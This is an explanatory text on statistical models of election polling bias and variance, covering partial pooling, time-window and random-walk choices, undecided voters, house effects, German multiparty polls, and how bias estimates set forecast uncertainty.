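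The measures also describe the polls rather than the aggregator, because none of the formulas include the aggregator's predicted standard deviation. If two forecasters use the same polls, and one publishes 80% intervals of ±1 point while the other publishes ±5, all three measures are identical for both. The measures still help a forecaster decide how wide to make the next election's forecast.

### One race by hand

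Suppose a Republican won 49.5% of the two-party vote in a Senate race, and five polls of 800 people each had put her at 51, 53, 50, 54 and 52%. The polls average 52%, so the simple estimate of the bias is +2.5 points.

To measure the scatter, we start with each poll's distance from 52: −1, +1, −2, +2 and 0. The squares of these distances add up to 10. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of polls, gives a variance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Sampling error alone would produce 1.8, so there is no sign of extra scatter and *τ* could be zero. Even so, all five polls had the losing candidate at 50% or more.

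Part of the 2.5 points may still be luck. The average of five polls has a standard error of 1.8/√5, or 0.8 points, and partial pooling allows for that. The full model needs a computer, but Tierney and Volfovsky give a formula for a simpler version that works in plain points and ignores the trend over time. If the biases of all races average zero, it reduces to

pooled bias = average error × ( *m*/*σ*² ) / ( *m*/*σ*² + 1/*s*² ),

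where *m* is the number of polls, *σ* is the standard deviation of a single poll, and *s* is the typical bias, meaning the standard deviation of the bias across races. A reasonable *s* for Senate races is 2.6 points. With a bell curve, that corresponds to an average absolute bias of 2.1, the figure that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found.

Here *m*/*σ*² is 5/1.77², or 1.60, and 1/*s*² is 1/2.6², or 0.15. The weight on the race's own polls is 1.60/1.75, or 0.91, and the pooled estimate of the bias is 0.91 × 2.5, or about 2.3 points. Pooling with the other races lowers the estimate by only 0.2 points.

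The answer changes with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Pooled bias |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3 |
| One poll, at 52% | 1.7 |
| Twenty polls averaging 52% | 2.4 |
| Single polls have a standard deviation of 2.8, not 1.8 | 2.0 |
| A presidential race, with a typical bias of 1.5, not 2.6 | 2.0 |

A rule of thumb from *Multilevel linear models* helps explain the pattern, because it implies that the information in the other races is worth *σ*²/*s*² observations. In the radon study, that was about five houses. With the average standard deviations that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimated, it is about one poll in a Senate race and two in a presidential race. Pooling therefore matters a lot for a race with one or two polls and hardly at all for one with twenty.

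The hand calculation treats *σ* and *s* as known, but they are estimates too, and *Hierarchical Gaussian Models* warns that plugging in a single value makes the answer look more certain than it is. The full model avoids this by estimating everything at once. It produces a large set of simulated draws, each a plausible combination of biases, trends and standard deviations for all the races.

Election-day bias depends on the order of the polls, which the calculation so far has ignored. Suppose the five polls ended 21, 16, 11, 6 and 1 days before the election, and the Republican's share fell steadily from 54 to 50%. A straight line through them reaches 49.8% on election day, so the election-day bias is only +0.3. If her share had instead risen from 50 to 54%, the line would reach 54.2% and the election-day bias would be +4.7, although the average bias is +2.5 in both cases.

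Five polls are too few to estimate a trend precisely, however. The end of the line has a standard error of about 1.5 points, almost twice that of the average. The model therefore also pools *β* across races, which moves a steep slope in a race with few polls towards the typical slope in other races.

If the polling bias in a race stays constant, changes in its polls are still informative. A candidate whose average rises from 52% to 54% has probably gained about 2 points, even if both figures are 2.5 points too high.

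### Why absolute values overstate bias

Without a model, the mean absolute difference between each race's poll average and its election result overestimates the average absolute bias. Taking absolute values stops the noise in the poll averages from cancelling out across races, which inflates the estimate.

The effect is easiest to see with polls that have no bias. The average of five polls of 800 people differs from the true value by chance, with a standard error of 0.8 points. Over many races these errors cancel, so the mean signed error is zero, but the mean absolute error is 0.8 times the standard error, or about 0.6 points. The analyst would therefore report a bias of 0.6 points even though the polls were perfect random samples.

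In an early draft, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues applied the simple method to the 397 races with at least four polls and found an average absolute bias of 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in governor's races and 1.4 in presidential races. The same method gave 0.5 points for polls with no bias.

Subtracting 0.5 from the other figures would be wrong, though, because the overestimate shrinks as the true bias grows. It shrinks because independent errors combine through their squares. The table shows what the simple method would report, on average, for polls of 800 people with only sampling error around their centre.

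| Polls in each race | True average absolute bias of 0 | True average absolute bias of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

With a Senate-sized bias and five polls in each race, the simple method is off by only 0.1. It does worst for races with a single poll and for offices where the polls are good. The published estimates fit this pattern, although they cover all 608 races, not just the well-polled ones. The model and the simple method both give 2.1 for senator and 2.3 for governor, but for president the model gives 1.2 and the simple method gives 1.4.

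Pooling can cause the opposite mistake. It moves each estimate part of the way towards the mean, so the pooled estimates are closer to zero than the true biases. In the example with five polls in each Senate race, the average size of the pooled estimates would be 2.0, when the true figure is 2.1. An analyst should instead compute the average absolute bias within each simulated draw and then average over the draws, which accounts for the uncertainty about each race.

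### What the study found

The estimates below are in points of two-party share, with the standard deviation of each estimate in brackets. They come from the final preprint by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues.

| | Senate | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute bias | 2.1 (0.10) | 2.3 (0.10) | 1.2 (0.07) |
| Average absolute bias on election day | 2.0 (0.13) | 2.2 (0.12) | 1.2 (0.08) |
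| Average poll standard deviation | 2.8 (0.07) | 2.7 (0.07) | 2.2 (0.04) |

If the polls had been simple random samples, the first two rows would be zero and the third would be 2.0 for Senate and presidential races and 2.1 for governor races. The bias in Senate and governor races is as large as the sampling error of a typical poll, and it exceeds 4 points on the margin between the candidates.

The first two rows are almost the same, so linear drift over the last three weeks accounts for little of the bias. The researchers also checked a second set of 7,040 polls from the last 100 days of 314 races between 2004 and 2012. Errors were larger early in the campaign, but they were about the same one month before the election as one week before. Tierney and Volfovsky later replaced the straight line with a more flexible trend and concluded that the original model exaggerates bias by about 10% for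 presidential races and 25% for Senate races.

Bias and standard deviation together roughly account for the polls' root mean square error. For Senate races, an average absolute bias of 2.1 points corresponds to a root mean square bias of 2.6. Combining that with the standard deviation of 2.8 gives √(2.6² + 2.8²) = 3.8, close to the actual root mean square error of 3.7. The same calculation gives 4.0 for governor, against an actual 3.9, and 2.7 for president, against 2.5. An exact match is unlikely because the root mean square error weights every poll equally, while the three measures weight every race equally.

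The standard deviations are harder to interpret than the bias because some of the extra scatter comes from survey weights, not from differences in firms' methods. The 30% correction for weights is an average from 21 polls by ABC, CBS and Gallup in 2012. If it held for every poll, a sampling error of 2.0 points would become 2.6, which would account for most of the 2.7 and 2.8 in the table. It would also mean that presidential polls, at 2.2, scattered less than weighted random samples should. This comparison is only a rough guide because the correction is based on three organisations in one year.

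The researchers found no consistent trend in average absolute bias from one election year to the next, which is surprising because survey response rates fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012. They suggest that weighting may have corrected most of the error caused by falling response rates without helping with the harder problem of predicting turnout. Their data end in 2014, so they include none of the presidential elections in which Donald Trump was a candidate.

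### Checking the model

A complicated model can estimate a bias where none exists. To test for this, the researchers simulated polls as simple random samples, keeping the real election results, poll dates and sample sizes, and fitted the model to them. The true bias was zero, and the model estimated about 0.2 points for both the average and the election-day absolute bias. The true standard deviation was 2.0, and the model estimated 2.1. The bias estimate cannot be exactly zero because every simulated draw contains some races with a small bias in one direction or the other, and absolute values do not cancel. The 0.2 points is small compared with the bias of 2.1 points in real Senate races.

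The results could also depend on the priors, the ranges of values the researchers considered plausible before they looked at the data. A Bayesian model requires a prior for every quantity it doesn't derive from others, including the mean *μ* and the spread *s* of the biases. The researchers gave the priors for *μ* and *s* a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logit scale, or about 5 percentage points, which allows large biases but makes enormous ones unlikely.

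They then refitted the model three times. With priors about five times as wide, every estimate in the table stayed the same. With priors about a fifth as wide, which favoured small biases, only the Senate's average absolute bias changed, from 2.1 to 2.0. There was enough data to outweigh either choice of prior.

The third alternative made more difference. It replaced the half-normal prior on the variance terms with an inverse gamma distribution, a traditional choice. The average absolute bias fell slightly, to 1.9 for senator, 2.1 for governor and 1.1 for president, while the standard deviation rose to 3.3, 3.4 and 2.9. The presidential standard deviation is hard to believe, since the total root mean square error of the presidential polls was only 2.5. Because the inverse gamma prior rules out variances near zero, the model estimates extra scatter even in races that have none. The researchers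 chose the half-normal prior to avoid this, so the original figures are better. The bias estimates are more robust, and an analyst who repeats the exercise should try more than one prior before relying on the standard deviations.

### Bias across offices in the same state

Most states hold several statewide races on the same day, so the researchers could compare the bias in one race with the bias in another. The correlation in bias was 0.50 between presidential and Senate races, 0.45 between governor and Senate races, and 0.39 between governor and presidential races. These figures exclude Utah in 2004, an extreme case with only two polls for each race.

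A correlation of 0.5 means that the bias in one race accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the bias in the other. If polls overstated the Republican candidate for president in a state, they probably also overstated the Republican candidate for the Senate, but there were many exceptions. Most people vote for the same party in every race, so unexpectedly high turnout among Democrats would make the polls wrong in the same direction for every office on the ballot. Pollsters who fail to reach some group of voters miss that group in every race they ask about.

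These correlations come from comparing races within the same state, but the researchers expected errors to be correlated across states too, and gave the 2016 presidential election as an example. The day before it, the New York Times put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 85%. Modest polling errors in the same direction were enough for Trump to carry Florida, Iowa, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

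## What changes the estimates: time window, undecided voters, polling firms and number of parties

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used three weeks of polls, a straight-line trend, two-party shares and no terms for individual firms. Other researchers have changed these settings and obtained different estimates, sometimes from many of the same polls. Before comparing two published figures for polling bias, an analyst should check that they were estimated with the same settings.

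### The time window

A poll from early September can miss the November result because it was wrong at the time or because voters changed their minds afterwards. Using only the last week's polls leaves voters little time to change their minds, but it discards most of the data. Tierney and Volfovsky assembled presidential polls from 2004 to 2020 and Senate polls from 1992 to 2020, all from the last 100 days of a campaign. Only 19% of them fell in the last 7 days and 43% in the last 21.

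Tierney and Volfovsky compared three models of how opinion changes. A static model assumes that opinion doesn't change, so the bias of a race is roughly the average error of its polls. The linear model of Shirani-Mehr and colleagues allows a steady trend. Their own model treats opinion as a random walk.

Forecasters such as Heidemanns and colleagues already used random walks to track opinion, and they treated support as hidden on every day of the campaign. Once the votes are in, election day is no longer hidden. Tierney and Volfovsky start from the result and work backwards:

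*θ*₀ = *v*

*θ*ₜ₊₁ ~ Normal( *θ*ₜ, *γ*² )

*p*ₜ = *θ*ₜ + *α*

Here *v* is the result, *θ*ₜ is true support *t* days before the election, *γ* is the typical size of a daily step, and *p*ₜ is the centre of the polls on that day. The bias, *α*, is constant throughout the campaign and is measured in percentage points. This is a hidden Markov model, because polls measure support with error and each day's support depends only on support on the adjacent day.

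The model trusts old polls less, and how much less depends on how volatile the race was. For a race with a single poll, if biases average zero across races, the estimate of *α* is the poll's error multiplied by

weight = *s*² / ( *s*² + *σ*² + *t**γ*² ),

where *s* is the typical bias across races and *σ* is the standard deviation of a single poll. This is the pooling formula for one poll with an extra term, *t**γ*², for the movement in opinion since the interviews. The table uses a typical bias of 2.6 points and a poll standard deviation of 1.8.

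| Days before the election | Weight if opinion moves 0.1 points a day | Weight if opinion moves 0.3 points a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 21 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

Several polls from the same early week add less than their number suggests, because all of them predate the same later changes in opinion.

An invented race shows how much the three models' estimates can differ. A Republican wins exactly half of the two-party vote. Five polls, taken 21, 16, 11, 6 and 1 days before the election, all put her at 50%. Three older polls, taken 100, 80 and 60 days before, put her at 56%. The estimates below leave out pooling and assume daily steps of 0.3 points for the random walk.

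| Model | Bias from the last 21 days of polls | Bias from all 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | +2.3 |
| Linear | 0 | −0.6 |
| Random walk | 0 | +0.4 |

The late polls were exactly right. In the static model, the whole early lead counts as polling error. The linear model's straight line has to slope downwards to get near the early polls, and it ends up below 50% on election day. Adding polls that were good for the Republican therefore makes the linear model estimate that polls understated her support.

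In Pennsylvania in 2008, many early polls showed strong Republican support. As Tierney and Volfovsky widened the time window, the static model gave a high probability that the polls had overstated the Republican, while the linear model gave a high probability that they had understated him. The random walk's estimate barely moved. In Florida in 2016, opinion shifted late towards Trump and the last polls were fairly accurate. With ten days of polls, zero bias was plausible under all three models. With more days, the static and linear models gave an increasingly high probability that the polls had overstated Clinton.

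Tierney and Volfovsky refitted each model with 60 different windows, from 1 day to 100. Under the linear model, the party the polls appeared to favour changed with the window in 67 of 221 presidential contests, or 30%. Under the random walk, it changed in 17%. Some of these reversals matter little, since a small shift can change the sign of an estimate close to zero. But even when the window ranged only from 14 to 28 days, the linear model's estimates varied more than the random walk's in 75% of presidential races and 82% of Senate races.

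The choice of trend also affects the standard deviation. If the trend in opinion is curved but the model fits a straight line, the polls lie further from the line, and that gap adds to the estimated scatter. For presidential races, the linear model's scatter beyond sampling error was two to three times that of the random walk model.

The random walk also has a weakness, because it assumes a constant bias. If Democrats become keener to answer surveys after a good debate, the model will treat the bump as a real change in opinion. *Electoral predictors of polling errors* (Chen, Körtner and colleagues, 2023) notes that in a large panel survey during the 2012 presidential campaign, the mix of people answering changed more from day to day than their voting intentions did. No model can separate changes in who answers from changes in opinion using published poll results alone. An analyst who uses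 the linear model can at least repeat the estimate for several time windows and report the range.

### Undecided voters

Two-party shares leave out undecided respondents, which amounts to assuming that they will split in the same proportions as everyone else. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, by three researchers at Australian universities, tests that assumption on 1,905 polls from 129 state presidential races between 2004 and 2016. The polls come from the last 35 days of each campaign, and every race has at least five. The researchers first fitted the original model without changing it:

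| | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute bias | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Average absolute bias on election day | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Average poll standard deviation | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The bias almost tripled between 2004 and 2016, while the standard deviation rose by only 0.2 points. Bias can't be measured until the result is known, so before the 2016 election forecasters could see only the scatter, which looked normal. Polls that agree can all be wrong, but a forecaster who judged the 2016 polls by how closely they agreed would have concluded that they were about as reliable as those of 2012.

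To find out how much of the 2016 bias came from undecided voters, the researchers wrote the Republican's share with the undecided voters included as

*y*′ = *y* + *u**θ*,

where *y* is the usual two-party share, *u* is the undecided proportion, and *θ* (unrelated to the *θ*ₜ of the random walk) is how far the undecided voters depart from a proportional split. Suppose a poll has the Republican on 42%, the Democrat on 46% and 12% undecided. The Republican's two-party share is 42/88, or 47.7%. If the undecided voters break 60 to 40 for her, *θ* is 60 − 47.7, or 12.3 points, and her share becomes 47.7 + 0.12 × 12.3 = 49.2%. The poll would look 1.5 points too low even though every answer in it was truthful.

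In the full model, the second equation gains two terms:

logit( *p*ᵢ ) = logit( *v*ᵣ ) + *α*ᵣ + *β*ᵣ*t*ᵢ − *u*ᵣ*γ* + *κ*

*κ* is the house effect of the firm that took the poll. *uγ* is the effect of undecided voters, and the minus sign is there because polls understate the Republican when undecided voters favour her. This *γ* is unrelated to the daily steps in the random walk.

The researchers fitted a separate model to estimate how many voters in each state were still undecided on election day. They did not use each poll's own figure for undecided voters because it is noisy and falls as the campaign goes on, so its effect could be confounded with the trend *β*. They used twelve values of *γ*, one for each combination of year and type of state: Republican by a margin of more than 6 points, Democratic by more than 6, or closer. They did not give each race its own *γ* because the model could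 not have separated it from the race's bias, *α*.

| | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters undecided on election day | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Average absolute bias from undecided voters | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Average absolute bias from house effects | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average absolute bias from all sources | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The parts don't add up to the total because they can have opposite signs. Without the undecided voters, the election-day bias in 2016 would have been 1.1 points, similar to that of earlier years.

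The estimate of 2.1 points for 2016 is probably too high. For 5.5% of voters to move the result by 2.1 points, *θ* has to be 38 points, so in a state where the decided voters were evenly divided, the undecided voters would have had to split about 88 to 12. The researchers report effects of up to about 4 points in some states. If the decided voters in a state favour the Democrat 60 to 40 and 5.5% are undecided, the Republican gains only 3.3 points even if she wins all of them. Some states may have had many more undecided voters than average. But all the states in a group share one *γ*, so the term can also absorb other errors those states have in common. The 2016 polls had such errors, including samples with too many college graduates. The researchers describe their evidence as an association, not a demonstration of cause.

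The researchers repeated the analysis on the 1,725 polls that reported an undecided figure, splitting undecided voters equally between the candidates instead of proportionally. The average bias in 2016 was 2.8 points instead of 2.6. Proportional splitting worked better in Utah and Iowa, and equal splitting worked slightly better in Maine and Alaska. The direction of the error also varied. In 2012, undecided voters in safe Republican states appeared to favour the Democrat, while in 2016 undecided voters in close and safe Democratic states favoured Trump. The researchers therefore recommend that forecasters draw the split at random in each simulation, which widens the range of forecast outcomes when many voters are undecided.

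### Polling firms

The same study estimated house effects for the 39 firms with at least eight polls in the data, which together conducted 85% of the polls. Some of these effects were large. On average, Remington Research's polls leaned 1.6 points towards the Republican, Mason-Dixon's 1.3 and Rasmussen's about 1.0, while the University of New Hampshire's leaned 1.3 points towards the Democrat. But averaged over all the polls of a race, house effects contributed only 0.2 to 0.6 points of bias, partly because firms leaning in opposite directions offset each other.

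Adding these terms left the average poll standard deviation at the same 2.1 to 2.4 points in each year. If stable leans had caused much of the scatter between polls, removing them should have reduced it. But the model gives each firm a single lean for 2004 to 2016, so if a firm leaned towards the Democrats in one election and the Republicans in another, the change still counts as scatter.

### The border between bias and variance

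Whether a firm's lean counts as bias or variance depends on the model and on who else polled the race. In another invented race, the Republican again wins 50% of the two-party vote. Firm A publishes three polls with her at 54%, and Firm B publishes three with her at 50%.

| Polls and model | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms, no house effects in the model | +2 | 2.2 |
| Both firms, with house effects | +2 | 0 |
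| Firm A only | +4 | 0 |

Firm A's methods are the same in every row. If it is the only firm polling the race, its entire error is bias, but if Firm B also polls the race, the difference between the firms appears as scatter unless the model includes house effects. Similarly, a change in opinion that the model leaves out appears in the bias, the standard deviation or both.

In a polling average, it matters whether an error shrinks as more polls arrive. Scatter between firms shrinks if new firms join the average, but not if a firm already in it publishes ten more polls. Two analysts can disagree about the standard deviation and still agree about which errors shrink, so it is safer to compare the total error of the polling averages than the shrinking or non-shrinking part alone.

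### More than two parties

*Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls* (Selb, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapts the model to Germany, where six groups of parties share the vote, using 5,240 national polls from the eight parliamentary elections between 1994 and 2021. The adapted model multiplies each party's actual result by a bias factor and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. If polls overstate one party, they must understate at least one other, so the parties' biases in an election always sum to zero.

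They kept polls from the whole period between elections, usually four years. A straight line cannot describe opinion over that long a period, so they fitted a flexible curve for each party in each election. They also included house effects for nine firms.

| Party | Average absolute election-day bias, in points of the vote | Bias relative to the party's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) | 3.2 | 10% |
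| Social Democrats (SPD) | 1.3 | 5% |
| Free Democrats (FDP) | 1.3 | 14% |
| Greens | 0.9 | 10% |
| The Left | 0.9 | 15% |
| Others | 1.0 | 17% |

The average bias in the German polls is about 1.5 points per party. This is lower than the 2.1 points for American Senate races, but it doesn't show that German polls are better, because the number and size of the parties affect the average. In a two-party race, both candidates have errors of the same size. In Germany, four of the six groups are small, and polls are unlikely to miss by many points on a party with 6% of the vote. For the largest party, the bias was 3.2 points. Small errors can also matter more in Germany, because a party generally needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament, and an error of 1.3 points on the Free Democrats could put them on the wrong side of that threshold.

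The variance of the German polls was on average 2.3 times what random sampling would produce. Their standard deviation was therefore about 1.5 times as large (the square root of 2.3), close to the 1.4 for American Senate polls.

House effects were small compared with the bias that all firms shared, and telephone and online polls did not differ clearly. The largest error came in 2005, when every firm greatly overstated support for the Christian Democrats, who still won. Selb and colleagues attribute such shared errors to similar methods across the industry, or to herding, in which firms adjust their numbers towards each other's. *Combining Forecasts for the 2025 German Federal Election* (Graefe, 2025) therefore uses an average of polls as only one of three components, alongside betting markets and statistical models. This helps only if the other components don't share the polls' errors, and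 most of them also use polls.

Each party's estimates rest on only eight elections, and the standard deviation of the Christian Democrats' figure is 0.5 points. The three firms that poll only online have few polls in the data, so pooling may have made their house effects look smaller than they are.

### Features of the race

The models so far measure bias without asking which races tend to have more of it. Chen and colleagues analysed 9,298 polls of 367 Senate races from 1990 to 2022. In the original model every race's *α* comes from a bell curve with the same mean. They let the mean depend on a feature of the race, such as whether an incumbent was running:

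*α*ᵣ ~ Normal( *μ* + *b* × featureᵣ, *s*² )

If *b* is clearly different from zero, polls tend to be biased in races with that feature. They tested the extra variance in the same way. They tested features one at a time because many combinations were rare. For example, only nine races had a Republican from an ethnic minority facing a white Democrat.

The estimates changed most clearly over time. In the 1990s, biases were large and differed widely between states. From the early 2000s they became smaller and more similar across states, and the polls scattered less. Between 2014 and 2020, most Senate polls moderately understated Republican support. That pattern disappeared in 2022, possibly because several new firms leaned towards the Republicans.

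Polls overstated support for front-runners and incumbents until 2004, but not clearly afterwards. Chen and colleagues found little evidence that polls overstate support for women or candidates from ethnic minorities, which contradicts a popular theory that respondents hide their reluctance to vote for them. They also found that the further ahead a Republican was in the last poll, the more the polls overstated her support. They interpret this as a sign that supporters of a trailing candidate are less willing to take part in polls. However, a last poll that is too high by chance raises both the candidate's lead and the estimated bias, so some of this correlation would appear even if all voters were equally willing to respond.

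Polls varied slightly less in races with higher turnout, more campaign spending or candidates who were further apart ideologically. *Replication Data for: Electoral predictors of polling errors* (Chen, 2025), the record for the later version of the study, covers 6,375 polls in 318 races. It describes these associations as weak, though the trend towards smaller and more uniform errors remains. The features are a poor basis for adjusting a forecast in both versions, and in the 2023 version they left most of the variation in bias and variance unexplained.

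### Carrying a bias forward

Subtracting the last election's bias from the next election's polls did not consistently make Senate polling averages more accurate when Morris (2026) tested it on past elections in August 2026, before the midterms. In many years, the adjusted averages were worse than the unadjusted ones.

AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) gives the average signed error for polls of all offices in the last two weeks of each campaign. All figures in the table are in points of margin, and a positive error means that polls overstated the Democrats. The last column gives the change in error from the previous election.

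| Year | Error in the polls | Error after subtracting the previous error |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +3.1 | – |
| 2018 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| 2020 | +4.6 | +4.5 |
| 2022 | −0.6 | −5.2 |
| 2024 | +2.7 | +3.3 |

From 2018 to 2024, the average size of the error was 2.0 points without a correction and 4.0 points after subtracting the previous election's error. After the 2026 midterms, Morris calculated in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that Democrats had beaten their polling averages by 3.5 points. Subtracting the 2024 error from those averages would have increased the miss to about 6 points.

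Correcting presidential years using only earlier presidential years would have worked better, cutting the error from 4.6 to 1.5 in 2020 and from 2.7 to 1.9 in 2024. But this rule was chosen after seeing the results, and AAPOR notes that polls have rarely erred in the same direction for more than a couple of presidential elections in a row. Pollsters also change their methods after a bad year. *Political Predictors of Polling Errors*, the German Research Foundation (DFG) report on the project behind the German and Senate studies, describes this as a basic difficulty in explaining polling errors.

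Past elections are therefore a better guide to the size of the next bias than to its direction. The table below lists what an analyst can and cannot learn from each measure.

| Measure | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute bias | How far the polls of a typical race missed together | Which party the next polls will favour, or how much of the miss was a late change in opinion |
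| Average absolute election-day bias | How far off the polls would have been on election day, if the model has the trend right | Whether the trend came from voters or from the polls, or what caused the remaining error |
| Average poll standard deviation | How widely single polls of a race scatter | Whether the centre of the polls is right |
| House effect | How far one firm's polls lean from those of other firms | Errors that all firms share |
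| Bias from undecided voters | How much of the bias is associated with the number of undecided voters | Whether undecided voters caused it, or how they will split next time |

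## Setting the spread a model should predict

Past elections show how large this year's polling bias could be, which is enough to calculate a predicted standard deviation. If the bias, the scatter left in the polling average and any change in opinion before election day are independent, their variances add:

predicted variance = *s*² + *σ*²/*m* + *d*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the bias across races, *σ* is the poll standard deviation, *m* is the number of polls, and *d* is the standard deviation of the change still to come. The predicted standard deviation is the square root of the total.

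### From average absolute bias to a standard deviation

Studies usually report the average absolute bias, but the formula uses the standard deviation, which is larger. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation, so the forecaster divides by 0.8. This converts the averages for 1998 to 2014 to standard deviations of 2.6 points for Senate races, 2.9 for governor and 1.5 for president. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggested using historical averages in this way because the bias of any particular race is hard to estimate.

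The figure of 0.8 holds only for a bell curve. Biases may instead have fat tails, with most small and a few very large. Pooling different years can produce this pattern even if each year's biases follow a bell curve, for example when biases are typically 1 point in one election and 3 points in another.

Forecasters often represent fat tails with Student's t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but makes extreme values more likely. Lowering its "degrees of freedom" parameter makes the tails fatter. The table compares three distributions, each with an average absolute bias of 2.1 points. The last column excludes every other source of error.

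| Distribution of the bias | Average absolute value ÷ standard deviation | Standard deviation | Chance of a bias above 6 points in either direction | Chance that a candidate polling at 52% wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.80 | 2.6 | 2.3% | 78% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 0.77 | 2.7 | 3.3% | 79% |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.71 | 3.0 | 4.6% | 80% |

With fat tails, dividing by 0.8 underestimates the standard deviation. The candidate's chance of winning still rises slightly, because more of the biases are small. A forecaster who used the correct standard deviation of 3.0 in a bell curve would give the candidate a 75% chance instead of 80%. The shape of the distribution therefore matters as well as its width, most of all for rare large misses.

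### Twenty polls and a candidate at 52%

Suppose that on the day before a Senate election, a candidate averages 52% of the two-party vote in twenty polls, and the poll standard deviation is 2.2 points. A forecaster who ignores bias calculates a standard error of 2.2/√20, or 0.5 points, and a chance of winning above 99.9%.

Including a typical Senate bias changes the answer completely:

√(2.63² + 0.49²) = √(6.93 + 0.24) = 2.7 points

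The candidate is now only 0.75 standard deviations above 50%, so her chance of winning is 77%. The bias accounts for 97% of the variance. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of polls.

| Polls | Standard deviation without bias | Chance of winning | Standard deviation with bias | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 82% | 3.4 | 72% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 98% | 2.8 | 76% |
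| 20 | 0.5 | over 99.9% | 2.7 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.2 | over 99.9% | 2.6 | 78% |

The poll standard deviation hardly affects the result. The example uses 2.2 points, the average for presidential polls, and the Senate average of 2.8 still gives 77%. Mistaking the 2.1 for a standard deviation matters more, because it raises the chance to 82%.

The choice of past elections matters more than either. If the same twenty polls were of a presidential race, the average absolute bias of 1.2 points for 1998 to 2014 would give a standard deviation of 1.6 points and a 90% chance of winning. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* estimated a bias of 2.6 points for 2016 alone, which would give a standard deviation of 3.3 points and a 73% chance. One year is too little data to rely on, but a forecaster who used only data up to 2014 would have been badly overconfident in 2016.

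Dividing by the number of polls also assumes that the polls are independent. Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, fitted The Economist's 2020 model to polls from 2016 and found that national polls in the last ten days varied much less than the model's simulated polls, which must vary at least as much as sampling error implies. One explanation is herding, which Cademartori added to the model by letting each firm publish a weighted average of its own result and the recent consensus. The scatter of the simulated polls then matched that of the real polls much better.

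If the firms in the example each moved halfway to a fixed consensus figure, the standard deviation of their polls would fall from 2.2 points to 1.1, and the standard error would appear to be 0.25. Half of any error in the consensus would remain in the average, however many firms published. This has little effect on a forecast that already includes a bias of 2.6 points, but it makes a forecast without a bias term even more overconfident.

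### Change still to come

Forecasts made earlier in the campaign also need *d*. If opinion follows a random walk with a typical daily step of *γ*, the variances of the steps add up, so

*d*² = *tγ*²

with *t* days to go. The standard deviation *d* therefore grows with the square root of the time left, and a wait four times as long only doubles it.

A forecaster who includes this term should start from the election-day bias, which is 2.0 points for Senate races. The other measure, 2.1 points, already includes some of the movement in the last three weeks, so using it would count that movement twice. The next table uses the same twenty polls and the two step sizes from the random-walk example above.

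| Days to go | Standard deviation, steps of 0.1 | Chance of winning | Standard deviation, steps of 0.3 | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 78% | 2.6 | 78% |
| 21 | 2.6 | 78% | 2.9 | 75% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 77% | 3.9 | 69% |

The expected change need not be zero. In midterm years the president's party has almost always lost ground between the summer and the election, so FiftyPlusOne shifted the polls-only part of its 30 July 2026 forecast by 1.7 points of margin towards the Democrats. It gave that shift a margin of error of about 4 points and added a range of about 5 points for events in a single race, such as a candidate dropping out.

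Forecasters have to choose *γ* partly by judgement. In *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024), Gelman describes setting it high enough to allow for plausible changes over half a year, but low enough for early forecasts to be informative. He also says today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the model will give later, so a candidate's chance should very rarely fall from 90% to 10%. If a model often produces such swings before the election, its early forecasts were too confident.

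### Why the polls cannot reveal their own bias

It would be better to measure this year's bias than to assume a typical one. Unfortunately, polls only measure a sum:

centre of the polls = true support + bias

If the polls centre on 52%, support could be 50% with a bias of +2 points, or 54% with a bias of −2 points, and the polls would look the same either way. More polls locate the centre more precisely but don't help separate support from bias, so statisticians say the bias is not identifiable from the polls. Comparing firms doesn't help either, because house effects leave out the error that all firms share.

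Only outside information can divide the sum. Suppose a forecast based on past votes and the economy puts the candidate at 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points, while many polls put her at 52% and the bias has a standard deviation of 2.6. The best estimate of the bias is the gap between the two forecasts, multiplied by a weight:

2 × 2.6² / (2.6² + 4²) = 0.6 points

Her estimated support is then 51.4%, and its standard deviation falls from 2.6 to 2.2. This improvement depends entirely on the outside forecast and the standard deviations the forecaster chose. Without an outside forecast, the estimated bias stays at zero with a standard deviation of 2.6, even after a thousand polls.

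Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2026), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, examined how much this affects The Economist's model. The model has a bias term for each state, with a prior centred on zero. The researchers gave the model the polls available 14 days before the 2016 election, then moved the centre of the prior by 0.75 of its standard deviation towards each party in turn, a shift of about 1 point in a close state. To avoid refitting the model each time, they changed the prior in 30 small steps and reweighted the existing simulations, refreshing them only when too few still carried much weight.

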